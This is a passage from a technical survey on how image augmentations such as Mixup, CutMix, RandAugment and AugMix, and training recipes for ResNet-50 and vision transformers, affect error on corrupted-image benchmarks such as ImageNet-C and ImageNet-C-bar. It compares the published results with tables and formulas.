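In Mixup, every value in the mask equals $\lambda$, so the result looks like a double exposure. If $x_1$ is a dog, $x_2$ is a cat and $\lambda$ is 0.7, the input is a strong dog with a faint cat over it. The loss is $-0.7 \ln p_{dog} - 0.3 \ln p_{cat}$, which is lowest when the network assigns 70% probability to dog and 30% to cat. Mixup draws $\lambda$ from a Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution. With $\alpha = 1$, every value of $\lambda$ is equally likely, while with $\alpha = 0.2$, a common ImageNet setting, about two thirds of the blends are more than 90% one image.

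CutMix uses a mask of ones and zeros in which the zeros form a rectangle at a random position, and it fills that rectangle with the same region of the other image. The rectangle's sides are $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times the sides of the image. For a 224-pixel image and $\lambda = 0.75$, the rectangle is 112 pixels on a side and covers a quarter of the area, so the label is 75% one class and 25% the other. Each pixel of a CutMix image comes unchanged from one of the two images, whereas Mixup alters pixel values everywhere. Lewy and Mańdziuk consider pixel-wise blending well suited to corrupted images and patch-wise mixing better suited to partly hidden objects.

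RandAugment works on a single image and keeps its label. For each image, it picks $N$ operations at random from a fixed list, with repeats allowed, and applies them one after another at the same strength $M$. The original list has 14 operations, such as rotating, shearing, posterising (reducing the number of colour levels), solarising (inverting the bright pixels) and changing the contrast. Its predecessor, AutoAugment, searches for a good set of operations, probabilities and strengths, which takes far more computation.

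RandAugment includes changes to brightness and contrast, which are also ImageNet-C corruptions. Researchers who study robustness usually leave such operations out of training, but people designing a recipe for clean accuracy have no reason to. Part of such a recipe's gain on ImageNet-C may therefore come from training on distortions similar to those in the test.

AugMix also starts from a single image. It follows these steps:

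1. Make three copies and put each through its own chain of one to three random operations, at random strengths.
2. Average the three results, with random weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ that add up to 1.
3. Blend this average with the original image, which gets a random share $m$:

$$x_{augmix} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

Long chains of operations can damage an image beyond recognition. AugMix averages several short chains and adds back some of the original image, which gives variety with less damage. Hendrycks and colleagues took the operations from AutoAugment but left out contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out a square), and they added no noise or blur.

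The other half of AugMix is its loss. For each image, the network makes three predictions: $p_0$ for the original and $p_1$ and $p_2$ for two separate AugMix versions. The ordinary classification loss applies to the original only, and an added term penalises disagreement among the three:

$$\mathcal{L}(p_0, y) + \lambda\,\text{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2), \qquad \text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\text{KL}[p_0\|M] + \text{KL}[p_1\|M] + \text{KL}[p_2\|M]\big)$$

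Here $M$ is the average of the three predictions, $\lambda$ is a fixed weight for the penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when all three predictions agree. In a hypothetical two-class case, if the network gives the correct class a probability of 90% on the original image but 80% and 40% on the altered versions, the penalty is about 0.11 before weighting. Each training step processes three versions of each image instead of one.

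### AugMix and MaxBlur pooling on ResNet-50

Hendrycks and colleagues compared AugMix with other methods on ResNet-50. The next table gives their clean errors and mCE values, along with averages of their per-corruption figures for each of the four corruption families. The asterisk marks AutoAugment without the operations that overlap with ImageNet-C. Random AA* applies randomly chosen policies from the same operations, Patch Uniform adds noise to random regions, and Stylized ImageNet is the training set with repainted copies described earlier.

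| Method | Clean error (%) | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 80.3 | 84.0 | 76.8 | 81.8 | 80.6 |
| Random AA* | 23.6 | 71.0 | 82.3 | 72.8 | 77.0 | 76.1 |
| Patch Uniform | 24.5 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 72.8 | 75.8 | 74.3 |
| MaxBlur pooling | 23.0 | 74.3 | 78.8 | 67.0 | 74.0 | 73.4 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 27.2 | 69.7 | 79.8 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 73.3 |
| AutoAugment* | 22.8 | 69.7 | 80.3 | 68.5 | 71.5 | 72.7 |
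| AugMix | 22.4 | 66.0 | 70.5 | 68.0 | 68.8 | 68.4 |
| AugMix and Stylized ImageNet | 25.2 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 64.0 | 63.3 | 64.9 |

AugMix cut mCE by 12.2 points, from 80.6 to 68.4, and also lowered clean error by 1.5 points. It reduced error on all 15 corruptions, with the largest reductions on contrast (21 points) and motion blur (18) and the smallest on brightness (7). Its advantage over the other single methods is largest on blur.

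The AugMix and AutoAugment* networks trained for 180 epochs, while the others followed a standard schedule, which normally runs for 90. Longer training could therefore explain some of AugMix's 12.2-point improvement, but probably not much of it. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained ResNet-50 with and without AugMix using the same published training settings. AugMix lowered mean error on corrupted images from 58.1% to 49.2%, which is a drop of roughly 11 points in mCE.

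MaxBlur pooling is the only architectural change in the table. It smooths the output of the pooling layers, which shrink the network's internal image. It gains 7.2 points over the standard ResNet-50, nearly as much as AutoAugment*, and is the best single method on weather corruptions. This would be a strong case for crediting architecture, but Hendrycks and colleagues used existing MaxBlur models and trained the other networks from scratch, so the training recipes may differ.

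The pattern of the gains is also odd. They are largest on fog (12 points) and contrast (11), followed by snow, frost, brightness and JPEG (9 each). Four of these six (snow, fog, brightness and contrast) are the corruptions where the two published ResNet-50 baselines differ most. If the MaxBlur figures came from Hendrycks and Dietterich's pipeline, the right baseline would be 76.7, and the gain would shrink to 3.3 points. The published numbers are not enough to tell whether they did.

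Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the components of AugMix separately, using a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C. Standard training gave 26.9% error. Applying one randomly chosen set of operations to each image lowered this to 17.0%, and adding the consistency loss lowered it to 14.7%. Mixing several chains of operations without the loss gave 13.1%, and the full method gave 11.2%. Most of the benefit therefore came from varied images, with smaller contributions from mixing and the loss. Applying AugMix on top of Mixup gave 13.3%, which is worse than AugMix alone, so combining augmentations does not always help.

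### Mixup and CutMix on ResNet-50

The AugMix comparison has no ImageNet results for Mixup or CutMix. Atienza (2021), in *Improving Model Generalization by Agreement of Learned Representations from Data Augmentation*, trained ResNet-50 for 270 epochs with each, keeping the other settings the same. The standard augmentation in that study includes colour jitter, and its AutoAugment was apparently the published version, which includes operations that overlap with the test corruptions.

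The last column of the next table gives a rough estimate of how much mCE should change because of the change in clean accuracy. The estimate uses the baseline recovered earlier from Taori and colleagues' data and the factor of 0.79 between mean error and mCE.

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Change in mCE | Change expected from clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.8 | 74.8 | | |
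| Cutout | 77.5 | 75.2 | +0.4 | −1.8 |
| CutMix | 78.7 | 75.0 | +0.2 | −4.9 |
| AutoAugment | 77.6 | 72.6 | −2.2 | −2.0 |
| CutMix and AutoAugment | 78.5 | 72.2 | −2.6 | −4.3 |
| Mixup | 78.2 | 69.9 | −4.9 | −3.5 |
| Mixup and AutoAugment | 78.3 | 67.6 | −7.2 | −3.8 |

CutMix gave the highest clean accuracy of any single augmentation but did not reduce corruption error. Its 1.9-point gain in clean accuracy would ordinarily come with a drop of about five points in mCE, so CutMix reduced effective robustness. It was worse than standard training on all three kinds of noise, by 5.3 points on impulse noise, and better on zoom blur and pixelation. CutMix did raise accuracy under a simple adversarial attack, from 24.9% to 34.5%, another sign that adversarial results are a poor guide to corruption robustness.

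Mixup lowered mCE by 4.9 points, but its higher clean accuracy would account for about 3.5 of them. It helped most on contrast (10.7 points) and frost (10.3), and barely helped on glass blur (0.8) or elastic distortion (1.5). The large gains make sense because Mixup blends two photographs, which lowers the contrast of both, and the frost corruption similarly lays a picture of ice over the image. Mixup and AutoAugment together gained more than either alone, and clean accuracy predicts about half of that gain.

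AutoAugment lowered mCE by only 2.2 points here, compared with 7.9 for the filtered version in the AugMix comparison. But Atienza's standard ResNet-50 started from an mCE of 74.8 instead of 80.6, thanks to some mixture of colour jitter, longer training and image processing. Augmentation helps less when the baseline recipe is already strong. These results date from 2019 to 2021, and the same augmentations may add less to newer networks with stronger default recipes.

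Atienza's own method, AgMax, adds a loss that rewards agreement between the network's predictions for two augmented versions of an image, similar to the consistency loss in AugMix. At 270 epochs, it raised clean accuracy for every augmentation but changed mCE by only −0.5 to +1.1 points. Training for consistent predictions does not seem to be enough to make a network robust to corruptions, and the kind of images used for that training probably matters.

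### Why the CIFAR survey seems to disagree

Lewy and Mańdziuk looked at results on CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version of a set of very small images in 100 classes. They concluded that Cutout, Mixup and CutMix "do not offer substantial improvement" over the baseline, whatever the architecture. That seems to contradict Atienza's results for Mixup. Three of the five networks in their summary come from the AugMix paper, where Hendrycks and colleagues measured these mean errors on CIFAR-100-C:

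| Network | Standard (%) | Mixup (%) | CutMix (%) | AugMix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 56.4 | 53.4 | 56.0 | 42.7 |
| DenseNet | 59.3 | 55.4 | 59.2 | 39.6 |
| Wide ResNet | 53.3 | 50.4 | 52.9 | 35.9 |
| ResNeXt | 53.4 | 51.4 | 54.1 | 34.9 |
| Average | 55.6 | 52.6 | 55.5 | 38.3 |

Mixup helped all four networks, by 2.0 to 3.9 points and 3.0 on average. Atienza's gain of 4.9 points of mCE is about 3.9 points of mean error, so the two results are close on the same scale. The disagreement over Mixup is mostly about whether its gain is "substantial", since three points looks small beside the 17 from AugMix. There is no disagreement over CutMix, which did not help in either case.

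Mixup's benefit also varies by dataset. On CIFAR-10-C, with the same four architectures, it lowered the average error from 29.0% to 23.5%, a reduction of about a fifth. It removed about a twentieth of the errors on CIFAR-100-C and lowered mCE by about 7% on ImageNet-C. The CIFAR comparison is not fully controlled, because Hendrycks and colleagues used a lower weight decay (a penalty on large weights) for Mixup than for the other methods.

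### RandAugment and AugMix on a vision transformer

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, trained the transformer ViT-B/16 on ImageNet alone, with and without augmentation. They applied augmentation only in the main phase of training, not in the higher-resolution fine-tuning that followed, and removed the operations that overlap with ImageNet-C.

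| Augmentation | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 77.6 | 50.8 |
| RandAugment | 79.1 | 55.2 |
| AugMix | 78.8 | 57.8 |

RandAugment raised the transformer's accuracy on corrupted images by 4.4 points and AugMix raised it by 7.0. On the recovered line between clean and corrupted accuracy, higher clean accuracy would account for about 3.1 points of the RandAugment gain and 2.5 of the AugMix gain. That leaves about 1.3 points of effective robustness from RandAugment and 4.5 from AugMix. These are estimates, because the line comes mostly from convolutional networks and a slightly different set of corruptions.

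AugMix's advantage over RandAugment grows with corruption severity, from 1.0 point at the mildest level to 4.1 points at the strongest. This may be why the two perform so similarly on clean images.

### Corruptions that resemble the augmentations

Training augmentations may mimic a corruption even when it is left out of them. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with one type of augmentation at a time, overlaying several randomly altered copies of each image in the style of AugMix, and tested them on motion blur. None of the augmentations included blur, but geometric ones, such as shifting the image, still helped a great deal, while colour changes did not help. Several slightly shifted copies of an image, overlaid, look like motion blur.

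To test this idea in general, they needed a way to measure how similar an augmentation is to a corruption. They took a network trained with only default augmentation and removed its last layer, so that it turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, $\hat{f}(x)$. A transformation $t$ is then represented by the average change it causes:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)\big]$$

They took many random samples from an augmentation method, found the one closest to the average of the corruption, and called the gap between them the minimal sample distance:

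$$d_{MSD} = \min_{a \in A} \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\rVert$$

$A$ is a set of 100,000 sampled augmentations, and the expectation is over random versions of the corruption. The formula uses the closest sample instead of the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. In one test, networks trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur kept a low error on impulse noise until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

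They then built 512 augmentation schemes from every combination of nine simple operations, trained a network with each, and compared the distances with the errors on CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation was above 0.6, so schemes closer to a corruption tended to have lower error on it. The exceptions were brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35). Solarising brought a scheme closer to impulse noise, since both add bright pixels, and sideways shifts brought it closer to motion blur. These results are correlational, but the schemes differ only in their operations, so it is fairly plausible that moving a scheme closer to a corruption reduces the error on it.

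If similarity explains much of the benefit, augmentations should help less on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. To build ImageNet-C-bar, Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions and kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C by their measure, including plasma noise, checkerboard patterns, concentric sine waves and the distortion from light passing through water. They set the severities so that a ResNet-50 with default augmentation would make about as many errors on it as on ImageNet-C, and they fixed the selection method before looking at how any augmentation performed.

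| Augmentation (ResNet-50) | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 58.1 ± 0.4 | 57.7 ± 0.2 | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 ± 0.2 | 55.7 ± 0.3 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4 ± 0.1 | 55.8 ± 0.3 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2 ± 0.7 | 52.4 ± 0.2 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 ± 0.2 | 56.6 ± 0.4 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
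| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

The errors are averages over five training runs ± one standard deviation, except in the last two rows, which each show a single model that others trained. The gains are differences from the default row.

AugMix and Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to random squares, have nearly the same error on ImageNet-C, at 49.2% and 49.3%. On corruptions dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C, AugMix keeps about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian only about 12%. Patch Gaussian's images closely resemble ImageNet-C's noise corruptions and little else, whereas AugMix produces a wider range of images, which makes it more likely that some resemble a new corruption.

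Most of these gains, but not all, are large compared with the spread between runs. A single network trained with Patch Gaussian and another trained with default augmentation would differ on ImageNet-C-bar by 1.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.45, so one comparison could easily show a difference of half a point or nearly two. The ImageNet-C gains from AugMix and the methods built for robustness are far larger than this spread, and the 3.6-point shrinkage for AugMix is also well beyond it.

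AugMix's gains on ImageNet-C-bar vary widely by corruption. It lowered the error on blue noise by 25.4 points, on single-frequency noise by 11.6 and on concentric sine waves by 8.4, which together account for 86% of its total gain. On four of the other seven corruptions, it changed the error by half a point or less, or made it worse. Blue noise looks a lot like impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues suspect that their distance measure did not capture the similarity. Without blue noise and the checkerboards, the default ResNet-50 has 57.4% error, AutoAugment 57.3%, Patch Gaussian 57.2% and AugMix 54.3%. The benefit from AugMix on truly unfamiliar corruptions may therefore be nearer three points than nine.

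To check whether ImageNet-C-bar is simply harder for good models, Mintun and colleagues tested five other models that do not rely mainly on augmentation, and found that error did not consistently rise from ImageNet-C to ImageNet-C-bar. ResNeSt-50, a convolutional network with a form of attention, had 44.4% error on ImageNet-C and 41.6% on ImageNet-C-bar, and a small vision transformer had 44.5% and 41.1%. It is questionable whether the transformer belongs in this group, since Mintun and colleagues cite the DeiT paper for it, and the DeiT recipe uses heavy augmentation. Still, the improvements of these two models over a plain ResNet-50 carried over to dissimilar corruptions, unlike most of the improvement from Patch Gaussian. ImageNet-C alone cannot distinguish a network that handles damaged images better from one that saw similar damage in training.

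### Compared with changes of architecture

The next table puts augmentations and architectural changes on one scale, points of mean error on ImageNet-C, with mCE figures multiplied by 0.79.

| Change | Network | Reduction in mean error (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment and AugMix | ResNet-50 | 17.1 | Mintun and colleagues |
| AugMix | ResNet-50 | 8.9 | Mintun and colleagues |
| AugMix | ViT-B/16 | 7.0 | Qin and colleagues |
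| RandAugment | ViT-B/16 | 4.4 | Qin and colleagues |
| Mixup | ResNet-50 | 3.9 | Atienza |
| CutMix | ResNet-50 | −0.2 | Atienza |
| ResNeXt-50 instead of ResNet-50 | | 6.7 | Hendrycks and Dietterich |
| Patches of 16 instead of 32 pixels | ViT-B | 4.1 | Qin and colleagues |
| MaxBlur pooling | ResNet-50 | 2.6 to 5.7 | Hendrycks and colleagues |

Moderate augmentations such as Mixup and RandAugment reduce corruption error about as much as the architectural changes do (about three to seven points). AugMix reduces it somewhat more, and AugMix combined with DeepAugment reduces it two to six times as much as the architectural changes. A gain of four or five points credited to architecture could therefore come from a difference in training recipes. Adding CutMix, however, should not reduce corruption error.

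In Mintun and colleagues' results, a ResNeSt-50 has 13.7 points less error on ImageNet-C than a ResNet-50 with default augmentation, a larger gap than AugMix produces. This comparison could mislead because they downloaded the ResNeSt-50 already trained, with whatever recipe its developers had used. The same ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has 41.0% error, which is lower than the ResNeSt-50's.

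More training data can have as large an effect as the strongest augmentations. Qin and colleagues' ViT-B/16 with RandAugment scored 55.2% on ImageNet-C after training on ImageNet alone and 67.2% after pre-training on ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times as many images. Its clean accuracy rose from 79.1% to 84.4%. The recovered line predicts that this rise would add about 12 points on ImageNet-C, almost exactly the gain they measured. The extra data therefore seem to have added accuracy but little or no effective robustness.

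The CIFAR-100-C results allow a more direct comparison because Hendrycks and colleagues trained the same four architectures with each augmentation. Under standard training, the best and worst networks are 6.0 points apart. Switching to AugMix lowers each network's error by 13.7 to 19.7 points. The augmentation also changes the ranking. The all-convolutional network beats the DenseNet by 2.9 points under standard training but loses to it by 3.1 under AugMix.

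## How training length and regularisation change corruption error

Recent recipes differ from older ones in more than augmentation. They run for 300 or 600 epochs instead of 90, and they add regularisers, which are methods that stop a network from fitting its training images too closely. Five of them are common:

- Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class from 100% to about 90% and shares the rest among the other classes.
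- Stochastic depth skips randomly chosen blocks of layers during training.
- Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step.
- Repeated augmentation puts several differently augmented copies of the same image into one batch.
- Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses it as the final model.

Longer schedules usually need more regularisation, because a network that sees each image 600 times can memorise it far more easily than one that sees it 90 times. Wightman and colleagues note that repeated augmentation and stochastic depth tend to improve the final result but slow down early training, so they do little good or even harm in a short schedule. When they applied their ResNet-50 recipes unchanged to a larger network, EfficientNetV2-rw-M, clean accuracy fell from 82.3% with the 100-epoch recipe to 81.9% with the 300-epoch recipe and 80.6% with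 the 600-epoch recipe. They attribute such cases to settings that suited ResNet-50 but gave too little regularisation for the longer schedules.

### Three recipes for ResNet-50

The table compares Wightman and colleagues' three training recipes (A1, A2 and A3) with the recipe used to train the older ResNet-50 weights in torchvision, PyTorch's image library.

| | Older torchvision | A3 | A2 | A1 |
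|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 90 | 100 | 300 | 600 |
| Training image size (pixels) | 224 | 160 | 224 | 224 |
| Label smoothing | none | none | none | 0.1 |
| Stochastic depth | none | none | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Repeated augmentation | no | no | yes | yes |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Mixup α | none | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 76.1 | 78.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 |

The older recipe uses a different optimiser, so its weight decay is not comparable with that of the three newer recipes. Among the newer recipes, longer schedules get more regularisation, except for weight decay, which is half as large in A1 as in the shorter A2.

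Training for 300 epochs instead of 100 adds 1.7 points of clean accuracy. Training for 600 adds another 0.6 points and takes 55 more hours on four GPUs. These gains are not due to length alone, because the 100-epoch recipe (A3) also trains on smaller images and only the 600-epoch recipe (A1) uses label smoothing.

If these models lay exactly on the baseline recovered from Taori and colleagues' data, their accuracy on corrupted images would be 44.6% for the older weights, 48.5% for A3, 52.1% for A2 and 53.4% for A1. It is uncertain whether they do, because a published mCE for A3, A2 or A1 is hard to find.

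*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) reports ImageNet-C results for 48 ResNet-50s that differ only in training, including A3 and torchvision's newer weights. It uses 19 corruptions and plain accuracy, so its results do not convert to mCE. Gavrikov and Keuper evaluated every model on one system because they had found that some published results came from inconsistent image processing, which also affects the published ResNet-50 baselines. The training recipe also changed results on ImageNet-A, a set of naturally difficult photographs, where A3 did 10.4% worse than torchvision's newer weights.

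### Measured corruption error under old and new recipes

In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compare their own training method with baselines that include ResNet-50 trained with torchvision's older and newer recipes. The newer recipe lowered mCE from 76.7 to 66.5. It runs for 600 epochs and includes label smoothing, repeated augmentation, weight averaging, Mixup, CutMix, random erasing and TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen operation to each image, often at high strength. The model trained with the older recipe has 75.7% clean accuracy, slightly less than the 76.1% of the released weights, so Yang, Shi and colleagues probably trained it themselves.

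They also added single ingredients to the 90-epoch recipe. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, a second paper by Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), reports the same kind of baseline for CutMix and for dropout, which switches off random units during training. The last column of the next table gives the change in mCE estimated from clean accuracy alone, using the same method as the augmentation tables.

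| Change to the older recipe | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Change in mCE | Change expected from clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 76.7 | | |
| Dropout | 76.3 | 76.4 | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| Label smoothing | 76.6 | 75.2 | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| CutMix | 76.9 | 76.9 | +0.2 | −2.9 |
| Mixup | 76.7 | 71.7 | −5.0 | −2.4 |
| TrivialAugment | 76.7 | 70.3 | −6.4 | −2.4 |
| Newer recipe, 600 epochs | 80.7 | 66.5 | −10.2 | −13.0 |

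At 90 epochs, label smoothing and dropout lower mCE by less than their gain in clean accuracy would predict. Stochastic depth alone did not improve accuracy on ImageNet-C, which was 38.9% with it and 39.2% without it. This fits Wightman and colleagues' remark about short schedules. Neither paper isolates the effect of repeated augmentation or weight averaging.

Differences of about one point in mCE mean little here. The two papers, both from the same group, report mCEs of 72.8 and 71.7 for ResNet-50 with AugMix, at almost the same clean accuracy. A separate training run or a changed setting could explain that gap, and the 1.5-point difference with label smoothing is not much larger.

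The newer recipe raised clean accuracy by five points and cut mCE by ten, but the line predicts a cut of thirteen, so by that estimate effective robustness fell by about two points. TrivialAugment alone accounts for 6.4 points of the cut, which is unsurprising because its operations, like RandAugment's, overlap with the ImageNet-C corruptions. The full recipe has 4.0 points more clean accuracy than TrivialAugment alone but only 3.8 points less mCE, where the line predicts more than ten. CutMix is probably part of the reason, since it raises clean accuracy without helping on ImageNet-C. However, the recipe changes a dozen settings at once, so these results do not isolate the effect of training for 600 epochs.

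The recipe lowered the error score more on ImageNet-C-bar, Mintun and colleagues' set of dissimilar corruptions, than on ImageNet-C. The ImageNet-C-bar score fell from 79.4 to 66.1 with the full recipe, but only to 75.5 with TrivialAugment alone. Mixup alone lowered it to 71.4, so Mixup probably contributes a good deal of the recipe's benefit on unfamiliar corruptions.

The same change of recipe barely helped MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. Its clean accuracy rose from 71.4% to 72.1%, and its mCE fell from 86.2 to 86.1. The gap in mCE between MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50 is therefore 9.5 points with the older recipes and 19.6 with the newer one. Both gaps are fair measurements, but they reflect the training recipes as well as the architectures.

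### Label smoothing alongside strong augmentation

The effect of a regulariser also depends on the augmentation it accompanies. Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, studied a version of label smoothing that depends on how badly the augmentation has damaged the image. The idea is that a heavily distorted picture of a dog should not come with a label that is 100% dog. One of their rules for the amount of smoothing is

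$$\alpha(\phi) = \phi^k (1 - p_{min})$$

where $\phi$ is the strength of the distortion, from 0 to 1, and $p_{min}$ is the label confidence that remains at full strength. With $k = 2$ and $p_{min} = 0.7$, an image distorted at half strength keeps a label confidence of 92.5%, and one at full strength keeps 70%. A more aggressive setting makes $p_{min}$ equal to the accuracy of random guessing. With 100 classes, the confidence is then about 75% at half strength and 1% at full strength.

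Networks were trained with TrivialAugment on three datasets of small images, and their accuracy was measured over 19 corruptions. The table gives the Wide ResNet results as means over five runs ± one standard deviation.

| Labels | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | TinyImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 87.1 ± 0.4 | 62.6 ± 0.6 | 31.0 ± 0.9 |
| Fixed smoothing of 0.1 | 86.9 ± 0.6 | 63.3 ± 0.5 | 32.6 ± 0.8 |
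| Adaptive, $p_{min}$ = 0.7 | 86.9 ± 0.3 | 62.4 ± 0.4 | 30.4 ± 2.0 |
| Adaptive, $p_{min}$ = random guessing | 85.4 ± 0.9 | 60.0 ± 0.7 | 26.4 ± 2.1 |

The mild adaptive rule made no clear difference, and the aggressive one lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 1.8 to 4.6 points. The difference between fixed smoothing and no smoothing was within the noise on CIFAR-10, but fixed smoothing was slightly better on the other two datasets.

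Adaptive smoothing improved clean accuracy when Siedel and colleagues trained with only one of TrivialAugment's operations at a time, and it generally helped with random erasing and added noise. As they added more TrivialAugment operations, the gain shrank and then reversed, and the harm was greatest for corruption robustness. They recommend adaptive smoothing only when one narrow type of transformation dominates the training images. These results are for small images, and ImageNet may behave differently, but they are a good reason not to predict a full recipe's effect by adding up the effects of its separate ingredients.

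### Shallow layers over the course of training

In the second of their two papers, Yang and colleagues used linear probes to study which part of a network a recipe improves, because total error on corrupted images does not show this. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the output of one layer while the rest of the network stays fixed. If the probe does much worse on corrupted images than on clean ones, corruption has already disrupted the features at that depth.

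Probes of ResNet-50s trained with AugMix, Mixup or torchvision's newer recipe showed that all three narrowed the gap between clean and corrupted images in the deep layers, such as the 40th and 49th. In the 1st and 10th layers, it stayed almost the same as under ordinary training.

They then followed a smaller network, ResNet-18, through training and compared its internal features for clean and corrupted versions of the same images, using a similarity score called centred kernel alignment. In the shallow layers, similarity peaked early in training and then declined, more steeply for severe corruptions. In the deeper layers, it fluctuated without a clear trend. An estimate of how much information the clean and corrupted features share showed the same pattern.

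To find out whether this loss matters for accuracy, they tried two changes to ordinary training, neither of which touches the architecture:

1. Early-Phase Stabilization trains the whole network normally up to a chosen epoch, then freezes the shallow layers while the deep layers continue to learn.
2. Asymmetric Weight Reversion saves a copy of the shallow weights early in training. At a later epoch it puts the saved weights back and continues with a much lower learning rate for those layers.

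With the ordinary 90-epoch recipe, ResNet-50 classified 39.2% of the ImageNet-C images correctly. Freezing raised this to 42.5% and rewinding to 43.1%. VOneNet, which puts a fixed front end modelled on the visual cortex before the network, reached 40.3% in the same comparison. Changing when the shallow layers learn therefore gained 3.3 to 3.9 points, compared with 1.1 points for an architectural change designed for robustness.

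Rewinding together with a stronger recipe reached 46.5% accuracy, but the comparison does not include the stronger recipe without rewinding. The paper describes the addition both as strong augmentation and as an improved training recipe, so its contents are unclear. Among the group's other baselines, the mCE for AugMix alone corresponds to about 43% accuracy when converted with the factor of 0.79, and the mCE for torchvision's newer recipe alone to about 47.5%. Based on these figures, the stronger recipe could account for anywhere from about half of the 7.3-point gain to all of it.

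Yang and colleagues applied freezing and rewinding to ResNet-50s trained with AugMix, AutoAugment, CutMix, label smoothing or dropout. On average, freezing lowered mCE by 2.6 points and rewinding by 2.8, but clean accuracy fell by about two points with either method. Effective and relative robustness were both positive on ImageNet-C, but neither method helped on average on ImageNet-C-bar, so the improvement does not seem to extend to unfamiliar corruptions.

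Their explanation is that robust features appear early in the shallow layers and later training destroys them. This fits poorly with one of their own experiments, in which robustness declined slightly as they moved the freezing epoch for ResNet-18 from 0 to 40. Freezing at epoch 0 should mean that the shallow layers keep their random starting values. If that works as well as freezing later, the benefit may come simply from limiting how much the shallow layers learn. Rewinding also gave similar robustness whichever epoch the saved copy came from, between 0 and 30. High feature similarity early in training is not enough to confirm their explanation, because a layer can also be stable when it has not yet learned to pick out fine detail.

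Architectures differ a great deal in how much they benefit from a change in training. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, Yang and colleagues averaged mCE over four corruption benchmarks. Under ordinary training, WideResNet-50, a wider version of ResNet-50, scored 88.0, and MobileViT-S, a small hybrid of convolutions and self-attention, scored 89.8. With frozen shallow layers, they scored 77.2 and 89.2. Changing only the training widened the gap between the two designs from 1.8 points to 12.0.

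### Comparing networks trained for different lengths

Suppose a paper compares a convolutional network trained for 90 epochs with a transformer trained for 300. The longer schedule should raise the transformer's clean accuracy, which lowers its corruption error. It may also give the shallow layers more time to lose stability, which would raise the error. The reported gap would combine both effects with that of the architecture. Matching the networks on clean accuracy removes only the first effect, since they can reach the same accuracy at different points in training. This is one reason to compare them at more than one training length, as Bai and colleagues did with 100 and 300 epochs.

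It is uncertain how much this matters, because Yang and colleagues varied when they froze or rewound the shallow layers, not how long they trained. The newer torchvision recipe trains for more than six times as many epochs as the older one, yet they found nearly the same gap in the shallow layers when they probed both, which suggests that length matters less than one might expect. The loss of stability may depend more on how far training has progressed through its schedule, and on the falling learning rate, than on the number of epochs.

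*Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues, 2025) gives more evidence that the early phase matters. They blurred the training images heavily at first and reduced the blur over the first 20% of epochs, to imitate how infants' eyesight sharpens. Compared with ordinary training, this lowered corruption error by up to 8.3% on CIFAR-10-C and 4.4% on ImageNet-100-C, and reduced clean accuracy marginally. But their method also keeps mixing blurred images into the rest of training, about one in five in the final phase, so that the network does not forget what it learned from them. Some of the gain could therefore come from these images resembling the blur corruptions in the test.

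### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

For pre-trained networks, the length of fine-tuning also matters. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned such networks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and measured effective robustness after every epoch. They tested on natural shifts, such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, and left out synthetic corruptions because methods that help on corruptions often fail on natural shifts. Their results may therefore not hold for ImageNet-C.

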